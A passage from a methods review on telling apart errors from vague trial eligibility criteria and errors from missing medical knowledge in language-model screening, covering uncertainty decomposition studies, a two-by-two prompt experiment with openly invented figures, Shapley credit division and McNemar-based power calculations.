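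Vashurin and colleagues tested their three parts with groups of small open models and with clarifications from GPT-5.6 Luna, a 2026 model. The clarification part detected ambiguous AmbigQA questions with an AUROC of 0.60 to 0.67, while the standard measures without clarifications stayed close to 0.5. In another test, the researchers deleted the information needed to answer a question from the passage given to the model. The clarification part reached 0.77 to 0.79, but total entropy without clarifications did nearly as well, at 0.73 to 0.78.

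One difficulty in applying the method to trials is that Vashurin and colleagues count both vague questions and missing information as specification uncertainty. In eligibility screening, the question corresponds to the criterion and the passage to the patient's record, so deleting information from the passage creates missing data rather than a vague criterion. To separate the two, an analyst would have to change the criterion and the record one at a time.

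Disagreement between models was a weak guide to errors. On clear questions, its AUROC for predicting a wrong answer ranged from 0.54 to 0.68. The entropy left after clarification did better in all six comparisons, with AUROCs of 0.71 to 0.81. These scores cover errors of every kind, so they don't measure how well disagreement would identify the errors caused by a missing fact.

### Rewordings, retrained models and repeated answers

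In *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs*, Taparia, Senanayake and colleagues (2026) take three measurements. For each, they vary one part of the process, keep the rest fixed and calculate the entropy of the answers.

| What varies | What the researchers did | What they meant to measure |
|---|---|---|
| The wording | Five rewordings of the question, one answer to each | Ambiguity |
| The model | Five versions of the same model, trained further with different random seeds | Knowledge gaps |
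| Chance | Five answers to the same question from the same model | Randomness in choosing words |

They tested how well each score predicted wrong answers from two older open models, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 3 27B. The table gives the AUROC for trivia questions.

| Measure | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Rewordings | 0.705 | 0.761 |
| Retrained versions | 0.499 | 0.498 |
| Repeated answers | 0.731 | 0.636 |

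The measure meant to detect knowledge gaps predicted errors no better than chance on trivia questions, where it should have done well because they mainly test recall of facts. The five versions were probably too similar, since they started from the same model and were trained on the same examples. A fact that the original model lacked would often be missing from all five. Models from different companies might differ more, but their training data overlap, so they can share gaps too.

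The scoring may also have added noise, because the researchers counted an answer as correct if its wording overlapped enough with the reference answer. But the other two measures worked with the same scoring. All three measures were weak on school mathematics problems. Gemma's score for rewordings fell to 0.334, which means its answers tended to vary more when they were right than when they were wrong.

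Rewordings are a poor measure of ambiguity, even though they predicted trivia errors. Taparia and colleagues asked for rewordings that preserve the meaning, so any gap in the original should remain in all of them. Neither "Is the patient's creatinine higher than the normal upper limit?" nor "Does the patient's serum creatinine exceed the upper limit of normal?" specifies the date of the reading. A model that always uses the latest reading would answer "not met" to both for Patient A, so the score would be zero even though the date is missing.

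The score can also be high when the criterion is clear. A model might answer a positively worded criterion correctly but get a negated version wrong, even though both mean the same thing. Rewordings therefore measure how sensitive the model is to wording. To test whether a criterion has two meanings, an analyst has to write versions that differ in meaning, as Hou and colleagues did.

Taparia and colleagues warn that their three scores overlap and don't add up to a total. For example, an ambiguous question can also make repeated answers vary more, because the model may interpret it differently each time. Consistent answers can also be wrong. On trivia questions where rewordings and repeated runs both produced little variation, 17% of the answers were wrong, compared with 83% where both produced a lot.

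### Inferring the cause from the answers

In *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?*, Nan, He and colleagues (2025) collected ten answers to the same question. They had a second model, usually o1-mini, use the reasons given in those answers to decide whether the disagreement came from an ambiguous question, a knowledge gap or both. Entropy discards these reasons because it reduces the set of answers to a number.

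In one example, a model was asked who was prime minister of Canada in 1920. Some answers named Robert Borden and mentioned that he served until July, while others named Arthur Meighen and mentioned that he took over in July. The model evidently had the facts, but "in 1920" was ambiguous. Answers about Patient A could similarly reveal a gap in the criterion if half cited last month's 1.0 and half the older 1.9.

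The researchers had no correct labels for the causes, so they clarified each question and measured how much the entropy fell. If the second model's labels were right, clarification should lower entropy most for the questions it had labelled ambiguous.

| Questions and model | Labelled ambiguous | Labelled both | Labelled knowledge gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AmbigQA, Llama 3 8B | 37% | 28% | 24% |
| AmbigQA, GPT-3.5 | 42% | 32% | 30% |
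| Science questions, Llama 3 8B | 67% | 54% | 52% |
| Science questions, GPT-3.5 | 28% | 24% | 24% |

The order was as expected every time, but the differences were modest. For questions labelled as knowledge gaps, clarification reduced the entropy of the answers by up to half. Either many of these labels were wrong or the clarified questions also supplied useful facts, as the rewritten trial criteria in earlier studies did.

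For knowledge gaps, the researchers also had the second model identify the missing fact, then added a passage about it from a web search. GPT-4o's accuracy on the physics questions it had been uncertain about rose from 30% to 72%. The researchers didn't test an irrelevant passage for comparison, so some of the gain may have come from other information in the passage or from a second attempt. They also examined 40 physics and chemistry questions by hand. Models still got 23 of them wrong with the passage, mostly through faulty logic or calculation, which look more like application errors than knowledge gaps.

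Nan and colleagues analysed only questions with an entropy above 0.89, apparently in bits. With two possible answers and ten attempts, only a split of five to five or six to four would exceed that threshold. If a model rejected Patient B nine times out of ten, its responses would not be passed to the second model, even if it quoted the men's limit in all nine explanations. For screening, it would be better to drop the threshold and also examine the explanations when the answers are consistent.

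### The dispute over dividing uncertainty

Many of these methods build on the traditional division between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the data or the question, and a better model can't reduce it, whereas epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model doesn't know and can be reduced. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, argue that this division doesn't hold for language models that talk to users.

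They argue in part that researchers use the terms in incompatible ways. Suppose a learner has narrowed the possibilities to two models, one that assigns probability 1 to "yes" and another that assigns probability 1 to "no". Epistemic uncertainty is then at its maximum if it means disagreement between the possible models, but close to its minimum if it means the number of models still possible.

They also argue that the two kinds of uncertainty are hard to separate in practice. They cite experiments, mainly on image classifiers, in which estimates of the two had rank correlations of 0.8 to 0.999. Estimates that similar can't show which kind is present.

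Kirchhof and colleagues' objection about conversation applies most directly to trial criteria. The uncertainty about Patient A is irreducible for a model that has only the criterion and the record, but it becomes reducible if the model can email the trial office. They therefore propose treating underspecification, where the user hasn't supplied all the information or defined the task, as a separate category.

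*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) describes another problem with using a single model. If the analyst treats one model as the whole range of possible models, disagreement between models is zero by definition, so missing knowledge is counted as noise in the task.

Some replies try to repair the division of uncertainty into parts. In one, Vashurin and colleagues specify what information is available before they measure anything. Ambiguity can't be reduced when the model has only the original question, but their formula shows how much of it a clarification should remove. They link each part to an action: asking for clarification, improving the model, or declining to answer. This largely answers the objection about conversation, but the estimates still depend on finding the right clarifications and on using a group of models that don't share the same gaps.

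There is also some evidence that models designed for the purpose can separate the two kinds of uncertainty. *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic-Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) tested models that predict human-readable concepts before giving an answer. Epistemic uncertainty tracked the models' errors, while aleatoric uncertainty was almost the same for right and wrong predictions. Ordinary language models don't have this structure, so the result doesn't show that their uncertainty separates as cleanly.

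Kirchhof and colleagues accept that the terms remain useful if researchers define them, for instance when choosing training data. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) cites a related argument that the boundary depends on who builds the model. In eligibility screening, the analyst can avoid much of the dispute by asking who could supply the missing information, because the answer doesn't depend on whether the model can contact the trial team.

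A measure of spread may also fail to reveal an incomplete record. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) warns that a model can silently assume a missing value and answer with confidence. If a model always assumed that Patient C's missing creatinine value was high, its answers would have zero entropy.

### Tests on clinical questions

No published study appears to have used these methods to separate specification gaps from knowledge gaps in eligibility screening. The closest test is in *Disentangling Ambiguity from Instability in Large Language Models* (Ziletti and D'Ambrosi, 2026), which studied systems that turn questions in ordinary language into queries for patient databases. In "How many patients over 18 have atopic dermatitis?", for example, "over 18" could refer to a patient's age now or at diagnosis.

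The CLUES method lists the interpretations of a question and generates several answers for each. It then calculates an ambiguity score from the differences between interpretations and an instability score from the variation that the interpretations don't explain. Subtracting one entropy from another to get the instability score often produced impossible negative values, so the researchers used a matrix operation called the Schur complement instead.

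Clinical queries that scored high on both ambiguity and instability made up 25% of the total but accounted for 51% of the errors. A hospital could use these scores to decide which queries to check first, but they don't show how many of the errors came from each cause. A query that a model answered wrong in the same way every time would have a low instability score.

The ambiguity score in CLUES compares the interpretations themselves, while the one used by Hou and colleagues measures how the interpretations affect the answer. CLUES would count "latest reading" and "any reading" as different interpretations even for Patient B, whose result is the same under both. CLUES may therefore be better at finding criteria that need rewriting, and Hou and colleagues' method at finding patients affected by the ambiguity.

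On general questions with known interpretations, the instability score predicted failures with an AUROC of 0.63 and 0.64 in two datasets, compared with 0.55 and 0.57 for ordinary entropy. The score's AUROC varied widely between models. It was 0.66 and 0.69 for Gemini 3 Pro, but near chance for Claude Sonnet 4.5, at 0.53 and 0.50.

*When Confidence Fails* (2026) took medical questions and added phrases suggesting that the information might be ambiguous or incomplete, without changing the clinical content or the correct answer. This tests whether a model's confidence responds to expressions of doubt, not whether the question has a real gap.

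### One eligibility policy in five framings

The study of VERDICT, the system that combines a language model with a logic solver, varied the instructions for eligibility decisions to create reference labels, not to screen patients. In *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales*, GPT-5 judged each pairing of an invented patient and a real trial under five sets of instructions. These presented the task as practical screening, protocol compliance, a step-by-step procedure, a checklist or an explanation, but the intended eligibility policy was the same.

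Of the 590 pairings, the researchers kept the 552 for which all five versions gave a definite verdict, and used the majority verdict as the label. The five versions agreed on 446 of these (81%), split four to one on 69, and split three to two on 37. Pairings did not need a stable verdict to be included, but the votes show which verdicts were stable.

Agreement across the five framings is weaker evidence than agreement among five experts, because GPT-5 gave all five verdicts. If it lacked a medical fact, it could make the same mistake every time. Each prompt also included the same five explanations from screening systems. GPT-5 had to give its own verdict before rating them, but they were already in the prompt and could have pushed its verdicts in the same direction.

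A clinician then judged 32 pairings, chosen to include many on which the screening systems had disagreed with the labels. The clinician initially disagreed with the label on 15. After seeing GPT-5's reasons, the clinician called ten of those 15 ambiguous, changed four verdicts to match the label and kept one unchanged. Seeing the reasons may have made the clinician more willing to accept the label.

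The written comments on the ambiguous cases suggest that the rule for missing data is unsettled. On a strict reading, a patient whose record doesn't mention a required fact is ineligible, but under the screening approach used for the labels, staff could check the fact at the first visit. Testing five framings of one policy can't show that a trial might prefer another. To test the effect of that choice, the analyst would have to state each missing-data rule in turn and compare the answers, as with the two creatinine clarifications.

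The same paper also tested whether the reasons a system gives for rejecting a patient are the ones that determine its decision. One model edited each patient's record to remove the stated reasons, and another checked the edits. Six set-ups based on GPT-4.1 or GPT-5 then accepted only 27% to 65% of the patients they had rejected. A clinician considered roughly 80% of a sample of the edits valid, so faulty edits explain some of the remaining rejections but probably not most. This is direct evidence that sorting errors by a model's explanations can identify the wrong cause.

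VERDICT's errors were easier to trace. The researchers examined all 59 cases in which the system, running on GPT-5 mini, disagreed with the official labels of a second benchmark. In 31 of them, the system interpreted the criteria correctly but handled missing information differently from the labels. Another 14 arose because the labels measured relevance, which is broader than strict eligibility, and 10 came from misread text. The other four involved either criteria that a patient record can't settle or a trial description that lacked its inclusion criteria. None of these categories is a gap in medical knowledge, although such a gap could be behind a wrong assumption about a missing fact.

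## Combining the tests into an estimate of each cause

To estimate how many errors come from vague criteria and how many from missing medical knowledge, an analyst has to apply both repairs to the same patients, first separately and then together. No published clinical study appears to have done this, so the procedure here combines steps from separate studies, and the numbers in its main example are invented.

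### Preparing the decisions

The analyst starts by rechecking the reference labels, because many apparent model errors turn out to be label errors. In *RadOnc-GPT* (2025), a model identified patients' outcomes after radiotherapy, and experts reviewed all 48 cases in which it disagreed with the original label. They found 30 label errors, 13 model errors and 5 cases they couldn't settle. In *Note-Level Phenotyping of Multiple-Sclerosis Notes by a Large Language Model* (Hier, Srinivasula and Carrithers, 2026), GPT-5.2 appeared to have wrongly reported 83 symptoms and signs, but 45 of them were probably in the notes.

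Reviewing only the cases where the model and the label disagree leaves some wrong labels uncorrected. If the model gives the same wrong answer as the label, nobody looks at the case. A clearer criterion might later lead the model to the right answer, which would count as a new error. The analyst should therefore also have reviewers recheck every decision where the model's answer changes during the experiment, without telling them which answer came from the model.

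Software can help choose which labels to check first. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) flagged a label in a set of medical calculations if at least four of five automated reviews marked it as suspicious. A physician agreed with all seven flags they examined, but this was a small test limited to the physician's own specialty.

The corrected label must reflect what the trial team meant. He et al. recommend keeping agreement with the label separate from clinical correctness, especially when a criterion is underspecified. If a patient's answer depends on a question the team never settled, the analyst should count that patient separately.

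The next step is to confirm that each record contains the facts needed to judge the case. Cases that lack a needed fact go to the record-completion test. For the rest, someone marks the relevant passages, and the model judges each case from those passages alone. If a wrong answer becomes right, the model had probably overlooked evidence, and the analyst records an evidence error. The main experiment then uses the same marked passages throughout, so that a longer criterion can't help a search program find better evidence.

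Repeated runs help separate stable errors from chance ones. Fagerberg, Sallander and colleagues (2026), in *Batch Size Effects on Mid‐2025 State‐of‐the‐Art Large Language Model Performance*, had models screen medical papers ten times in each set-up. They reconsidered a label only if GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5 Pro, judging one paper at a time, contradicted it in all ten runs. This led them to change five labels.

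For eligibility decisions, the analyst could run each prompt five times and use the majority answer. This reduces chance errors but doesn't remove them. A model that is right on 60% of runs will have the right majority only 68% of the time. If two batches of five runs with the unchanged prompt give different majority answers for 6 of 200 decisions, a change of six answers in the main experiment could be due to chance.

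### Four versions of every decision

In the main experiment, the model judges every patient under four prompts. The thin criterion is the original wording. The full criterion adds the trial's decisions, such as which creatinine reading counts. The medical facts, such as the usual limits for women, are in a separate note. Suppose that 200 decisions remain after the preparation, and that the model makes the following numbers of errors:

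| | No facts added | Facts added |
|---|---|---|
| Thin criterion | 60 | 48 |
| Full criterion | 30 | 24 |

This is a two-by-two factorial design. Unlike two separate ablations, it shows whether the effect of one repair depends on the other. Here, the full criterion removes 30 errors without the added facts but only 24 with them. The added facts remove 12 errors with the thin criterion and 6 with the full one.

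The two repairs together remove 36 errors, fewer than the 42 expected if their effects were independent, because some errors disappear with either repair. Take a woman whose creatinine was 1.4 mg/dL two years ago and 1.2 last month, in a trial that counts any high reading. A model that uses the latest reading and the men's limit of 1.3 answers "not met". Specifying in the criterion that any reading counts corrects the answer, because 1.4 exceeds 1.3. Supplying the women's limit in the note also corrects it, because 1.2 is above that limit. The error can therefore be attributed equally well to the vague criterion or to the missing knowledge.

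### Dividing the credit

An analyst who applies the repairs one after the other will give them different credit depending on the order:

| Order | Credit to specification | Credit to knowledge | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full criterion first, then facts | 60 − 30 = 30 | 30 − 24 = 6 | 24 |
| Facts first, then full criterion | 48 − 24 = 24 | 60 − 48 = 12 | 24 |
| Average | 27 | 9 | 24 |

The same problem occurs in finance. *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (2026) explains that replacing a forecast's inputs one at a time always accounts for the whole difference between two forecasts, but the share of each input can change with the order. The usual remedy is the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result. It averages each input's contribution over all possible orders. With two repairs there are only two orders, so

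specification = [(60 − 30) + (48 − 24)] / 2 = 27

knowledge = [(60 − 48) + (30 − 24)] / 2 = 9

The averages attribute 45% of the original number of errors to vague criteria and 15% to missing medical knowledge, leaving 40% unexplained. When there are two factors, these averages are the same as the "main effects" in *Factorial clinical trials in the presence and absence of plausible statistical interactions* (2026), a review of factorial designs in medicine.

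*Why did the distribution change?* (2021) lists four properties that only the Shapley value has together. The credits add up to the total effect. Two repairs that always contribute equally get equal credit, and a repair that never changes anything gets none. Credits calculated for separate groups of results can be added together, so the analyst can calculate a repair's credit for each patient and sum them.

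These properties make the division consistent, but they don't reveal a true cause. For the woman with readings of 1.4 and 1.2, the method assigns half an error to each repair because the test results don't favor either one. The average can also mislead someone deciding what to fix. If a trial team already plans to rewrite its criteria, adding the facts will remove six more errors, not the average of nine. The analyst should therefore report the ranges, 24 to 30 for specification and 6 to 12 for knowledge, along with the averages.

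Each added factor doubles the number of prompts. Adding an instruction to reason step by step, for instance, would bring the total to eight. *Portfolio Performance Attribution via Shapley Value* (2021) gives the general number as 2ⁿ for n factors and describes the exact calculation as impractical beyond about ten factors.

### What the remaining errors can contain

The 24 remaining errors may not all be application errors. The protocol may have left open a question that nobody noticed, or the note may have lacked a fact the model needed. For example, a note about creatinine limits doesn't help a model recognise a drug in the patient's record. The model may also have ignored the added text, misread a marked passage or been graded against a label that is still wrong. The added text may even have caused some of the errors.

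The nine errors credited to knowledge may also include recall failures, which a knowledge probe can help separate from true knowledge gaps.

### Following each decision

As with a single rewrite, the totals don't show whether any right answers turned wrong. The table shows one set of individual results that would add up to the invented totals.

| Number of decisions | Thin | Full | Thin with facts | Full with facts | Interpretation |
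|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 130 | Right | Right | Right | Right | No repair needed |
| 28 | Wrong | Right | Wrong | Right | Only the full criterion helps |
| 8 | Wrong | Wrong | Right | Right | Only the facts help |
| 8 | Wrong | Right | Right | Right | Either repair is enough |
| 2 | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Right | Both repairs are necessary |
| 14 | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Neither repair helps |
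| 6 | Right | Wrong | Right | Wrong | The full criterion misleads the model |
| 4 | Right | Right | Wrong | Wrong | The facts mislead the model |

The repairs corrected 46 of the original 60 errors but caused ten new ones, leaving 24 errors, a net reduction of 36. If we count only the corrected errors, specification gets credit for 33 and knowledge for 13. Subtracting the six new errors caused by the full criterion and the four caused by the facts gives the 27 and 9 calculated earlier.

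The new errors need a different response from the 14 that neither repair corrected. For example, a note about the limit for women might lead a model to apply that limit to a man with a creatinine of 1.2. The analyst could prevent this error by rewording the note, but rewording may not correct any of the 14.

Two methods can have nearly the same total score but get different questions right. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) used 200 questions to compare two ways of selecting frames from a video. One method was right on 18 questions that the other got wrong, and the reverse happened on 17, so the totals differed by only one question even though the methods' results differed on 35.

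### Testing whether a repair made a difference

McNemar's test compares two versions of a prompt on the same cases. It uses only the decisions that change between right and wrong, since the others don't favour either version. If b is the number of corrected answers and c the number of new errors, then

z = (b − c) / √(b + c)

If the repair had no effect, b and c should be about equal and z close to zero. A z above 1.96 or below −1.96 corresponds to a p-value under 0.05, which means that a split at least this uneven would occur less than 5% of the time if corrections and new errors were equally likely.

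Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, compared several versions of the test and recommend one called mid-p, which works well in small samples. The traditional exact version is often too cautious. In one of their examples, seven children developed a lung problem after a transplant and one child recovered from it. The exact test gave a p-value of 0.070 and the mid-p test 0.039. For the invented screening data, the mid-p results are:

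| Repair | Corrected | Newly wrong | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full criterion, no facts added | 36 | 6 | Below 0.001 |
| Full criterion, facts already added | 30 | 6 | Below 0.001 |
| Facts, thin criterion | 16 | 4 | 0.007 |
| Facts, full criterion | 10 | 4 | 0.12 |

The full criterion clearly helps with or without the facts. The facts help when the criterion is vague, but there is only weak evidence that they still help once it is clear. The net gain of six isn't enough to judge this. Six corrections with no new errors would give a p-value of 0.016, whereas 50 corrections with 44 new errors would be compatible with chance.

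Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, gives a formula for the number of cases a paired comparison needs. For a rough plan with an 80% chance of detecting a real effect at the 5% level, it simplifies to

cases needed ≈ 7.85 × share of decisions that change / (net improvement)²

The full criterion alone changes 21% of the decisions and improves accuracy by 15 percentage points, so about 75 cases would be enough to detect the improvement. The facts alone change 10% and improve accuracy by 6 points, which would take about 220 cases to detect. When the full criterion is already in place, adding the facts changes 7% and improves accuracy by only 3 points, which would take about 610. A study of 200 decisions is therefore large enough to measure the main effect of the criterion well, but too small to show whether the facts help once the full criterion is in place.

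*Qistas* (2026), a protocol for testing whether models treat groups fairly, calculates how uneven the changes must be for a small study to detect an effect. With 20 changed answers, at least 80% must go the same way to give the study an 80% chance of detection. The invented result for the facts with the thin criterion, 16 against 4, is exactly at that limit.

Using the same patients in all versions reduces the number of cases needed. In 40 comparisons from a public ranking of language models, Kotawala found that a paired test typically needed less than half as many cases as a formula for separate samples would give. Kotawala also warns that users of some common calculators can end up with half the cases they need if they adjust the result for pairing incorrectly.

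### Decisions that aren't independent

The formula assumes that the decisions are independent, but 200 decisions might involve only ten criteria and 20 patients. If someone rewrites one criterion badly, all 20 decisions on it can change together. A common correction multiplies the number of cases needed by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of decisions per criterion and r is the correlation between their changes. With 20 decisions per criterion, a correlation of 0.05 nearly doubles the number needed, from about 610 to 1,200.

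Accounting for related questions can change conclusions. In Kotawala's analysis of a 12,032-question test, the sample was too small to separate four of nine neighbouring pairs of models. When Kotawala took into account that questions on the same subject are related, it was too small to separate six of the nine.

An analyst can also estimate the uncertainty by resampling, which means repeatedly drawing new samples from the existing results and recalculating the estimate. Hier and colleagues drew whole notes, so that the 17 decisions about each note stayed together. In eligibility screening, the analyst should draw whole criteria, then repeat the process with whole patients as a check. Even if all 200 invented decisions were independent, the 95% interval would be about 16 to 38 for the specification estimate of 27, and about 2 to 16 for the knowledge estimate of 9. Related decisions would usually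 widen both intervals.

### Safeguards

The estimates depend on the quality of the added text. Someone who hasn't seen the test labels should write out the full criterion from the trial protocol and ask the trial team about anything the protocol leaves open. Otherwise the text may reflect the annotators' habits, as the refined n2c2 definitions may.

The writer should also mark each added sentence as a trial decision or a medical fact. The question of who could supply the information settles most cases:

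| Added text | Type | Where it belongs |
|---|---|---|
| "Use the most recent reading" | Trial decision | Full criterion |
| "Women usually have a lower upper limit than men" | Medical fact | Separate note |
| "Above 1.3 mg/dL for men or 1.1 for women" | Both | Neither, until the writer has separated the two |

The writer can replace the last sentence with "use the limits of the laboratory that performed the test" and put the usual ranges in the note. If the trial requires those exact numbers, the analyst should keep them in the full criterion and report such criteria separately, because some of the errors attributed to vague criteria may be due to missing medical knowledge.

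Irrelevant text keeps the prompts about the same length, as in a single knowledge ablation. The prompt with the thin criterion and no facts gets two pieces of irrelevant text, and each prompt with one repair gets one.

The patients used to develop the text must not appear in the final test. In *Large Language Model Symptom Identification From Clinical Text*, McMurry, Phelan and colleagues (2025) used 103 emergency notes to choose among 20 combinations of prompt and output format for each model, then tested the best ones on 202 other notes. An analyst could likewise use one group of patients to find out which facts a model lacks and another group to measure the effect of supplying them.

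McMurry and colleagues' results are also a reason to test several models. GPT-4 did best with a prompt that listed what counted as each symptom, while GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 did best with the shortest prompt, which only told them to act as chart reviewers. These are old models, and GPT-5.2 may be less sensitive to the prompt. When Hier and colleagues varied the length of the definitions and rules they gave GPT-5.2, the differences were modest, though they used only ten notes. An estimate of 27 and 9 therefore describes one model on one set of criteria. A newer model might have more of the medical knowledge, which would reduce the knowledge share, or infer the intended meaning of the criteria more accurately, which would reduce the specification share even if the criteria were no clearer.

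### The nearest published designs

Several studies have used parts of this procedure. In *Prompt engineering of large language models for paper screening in medical meta-analyses*, Adam, Abosabie and colleagues (2026) came close to the crossed design, but their models screened research papers, not patients. They wrote 515 prompts that varied in screening instructions, length and amount of information about the review. Each combination had at least ten prompts, which reduces the risk that the wording of a single prompt determines the result. Including the review's selection criteria raised F1 by about 8 percentage points, but the models found more of the relevant papers when they had less information. The study did not test the effect of adding medical facts, and its three models, from the Llama 3 and Mistral families, date from 2024.

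In trial matching, Zhou and colleagues tested two parts of SatIR on the same 50 patients. In one test they removed the links to the medical vocabulary that expand the patient's facts, and in the other they removed 1,190 default values for facts missing from the notes. They didn't remove both together, so we can't tell whether the effects overlap. Shi and colleagues tested all four combinations of added explanations and step-by-step reasoning, but their explanations mixed medical facts with clarifications of the criteria.

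Other clinical studies have crossed different factors. For example, *Validation Bias in Large Language Model Responses to Cancer Treatment Queries* (2026) crossed two conversation formats, two types of treatment and two ways of framing the question. The design is therefore practical for clinical tests of language models, though nobody seems to have applied it to vague criteria and missing medical knowledge.

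### Why regression can't replace the experiment

Analysing existing results takes less work because it requires no new prompts, and it can cover thousands of cases. The analyst describes each case by features such as the length of the criterion, then uses regression, a statistical method for predicting an outcome from several features, to see which features are associated with errors.

In *What Makes Software Issue Resolution Tasks Difficult for Agents?*, Al-Haque and Johnson (2026) did this with 45,769 programming tasks attempted by one model, Qwen3-Coder-480B. They measured features of the task description's wording, the correct fix, and the codebase the model had to work in, then tested how well each group of features predicted the model's success. The AUROC in the table measures how well the features separate tasks the model solved at least once from those it never solved. The last column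 is the share of the variation in success rates that the features explain.

| Features | AUROC | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|
| Task description | 0.599 | 2.5% |
| Correct fix | 0.846 | 37.5% |
| Code collection | 0.839 | 35.0% |
| Fix and code collection | 0.861 | 40.1% |
| All three | 0.863 | 40.6% |

The description explains 2.5% of the variation on its own but adds only 0.5 percentage points after the other features, so the share a regression attributes to each feature also depends on the order in which they are added. The description's wording seemed to matter more for tasks of average difficulty. For 70.3% of these, at least one feature of the description was among the five that most influenced the prediction, compared with 26.8% of easy tasks and 6.8% of hard ones. But a feature can be in the top five and still have a small effect, particularly when the others are weak.

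The features of the description were mostly grammatical, such as the number of pronouns or linked phrases, so the results don't show that unclear instructions rarely cause failures. Al-Haque and Johnson acknowledge that these features are conditions in which ambiguity can arise, not ambiguity itself. By these measures, "serum creatinine above the upper limit of normal" looks clear because it is short and has no pronouns, even though it lacks a date.

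Better features would solve only part of the problem, because the causes often occur together. If the vaguest criteria in a trial also required the rarest medical facts, both features would predict errors, and a regression would have little basis for separating their effects. The experiment avoids this by changing the wording and the facts independently for the same patients.

Regression can even predict the wrong direction for an effect. *AI-Driven Patient Screening for Clinical Trials in Pancreatic Cancer* links longer criteria to more disagreement, so a prediction based on length alone would be that adding a date and a limit to the creatinine criterion causes more errors. Only running the model with both versions can show whether it does. Regression can still help choose which criteria to test, for example by identifying those on which a model fails most often.
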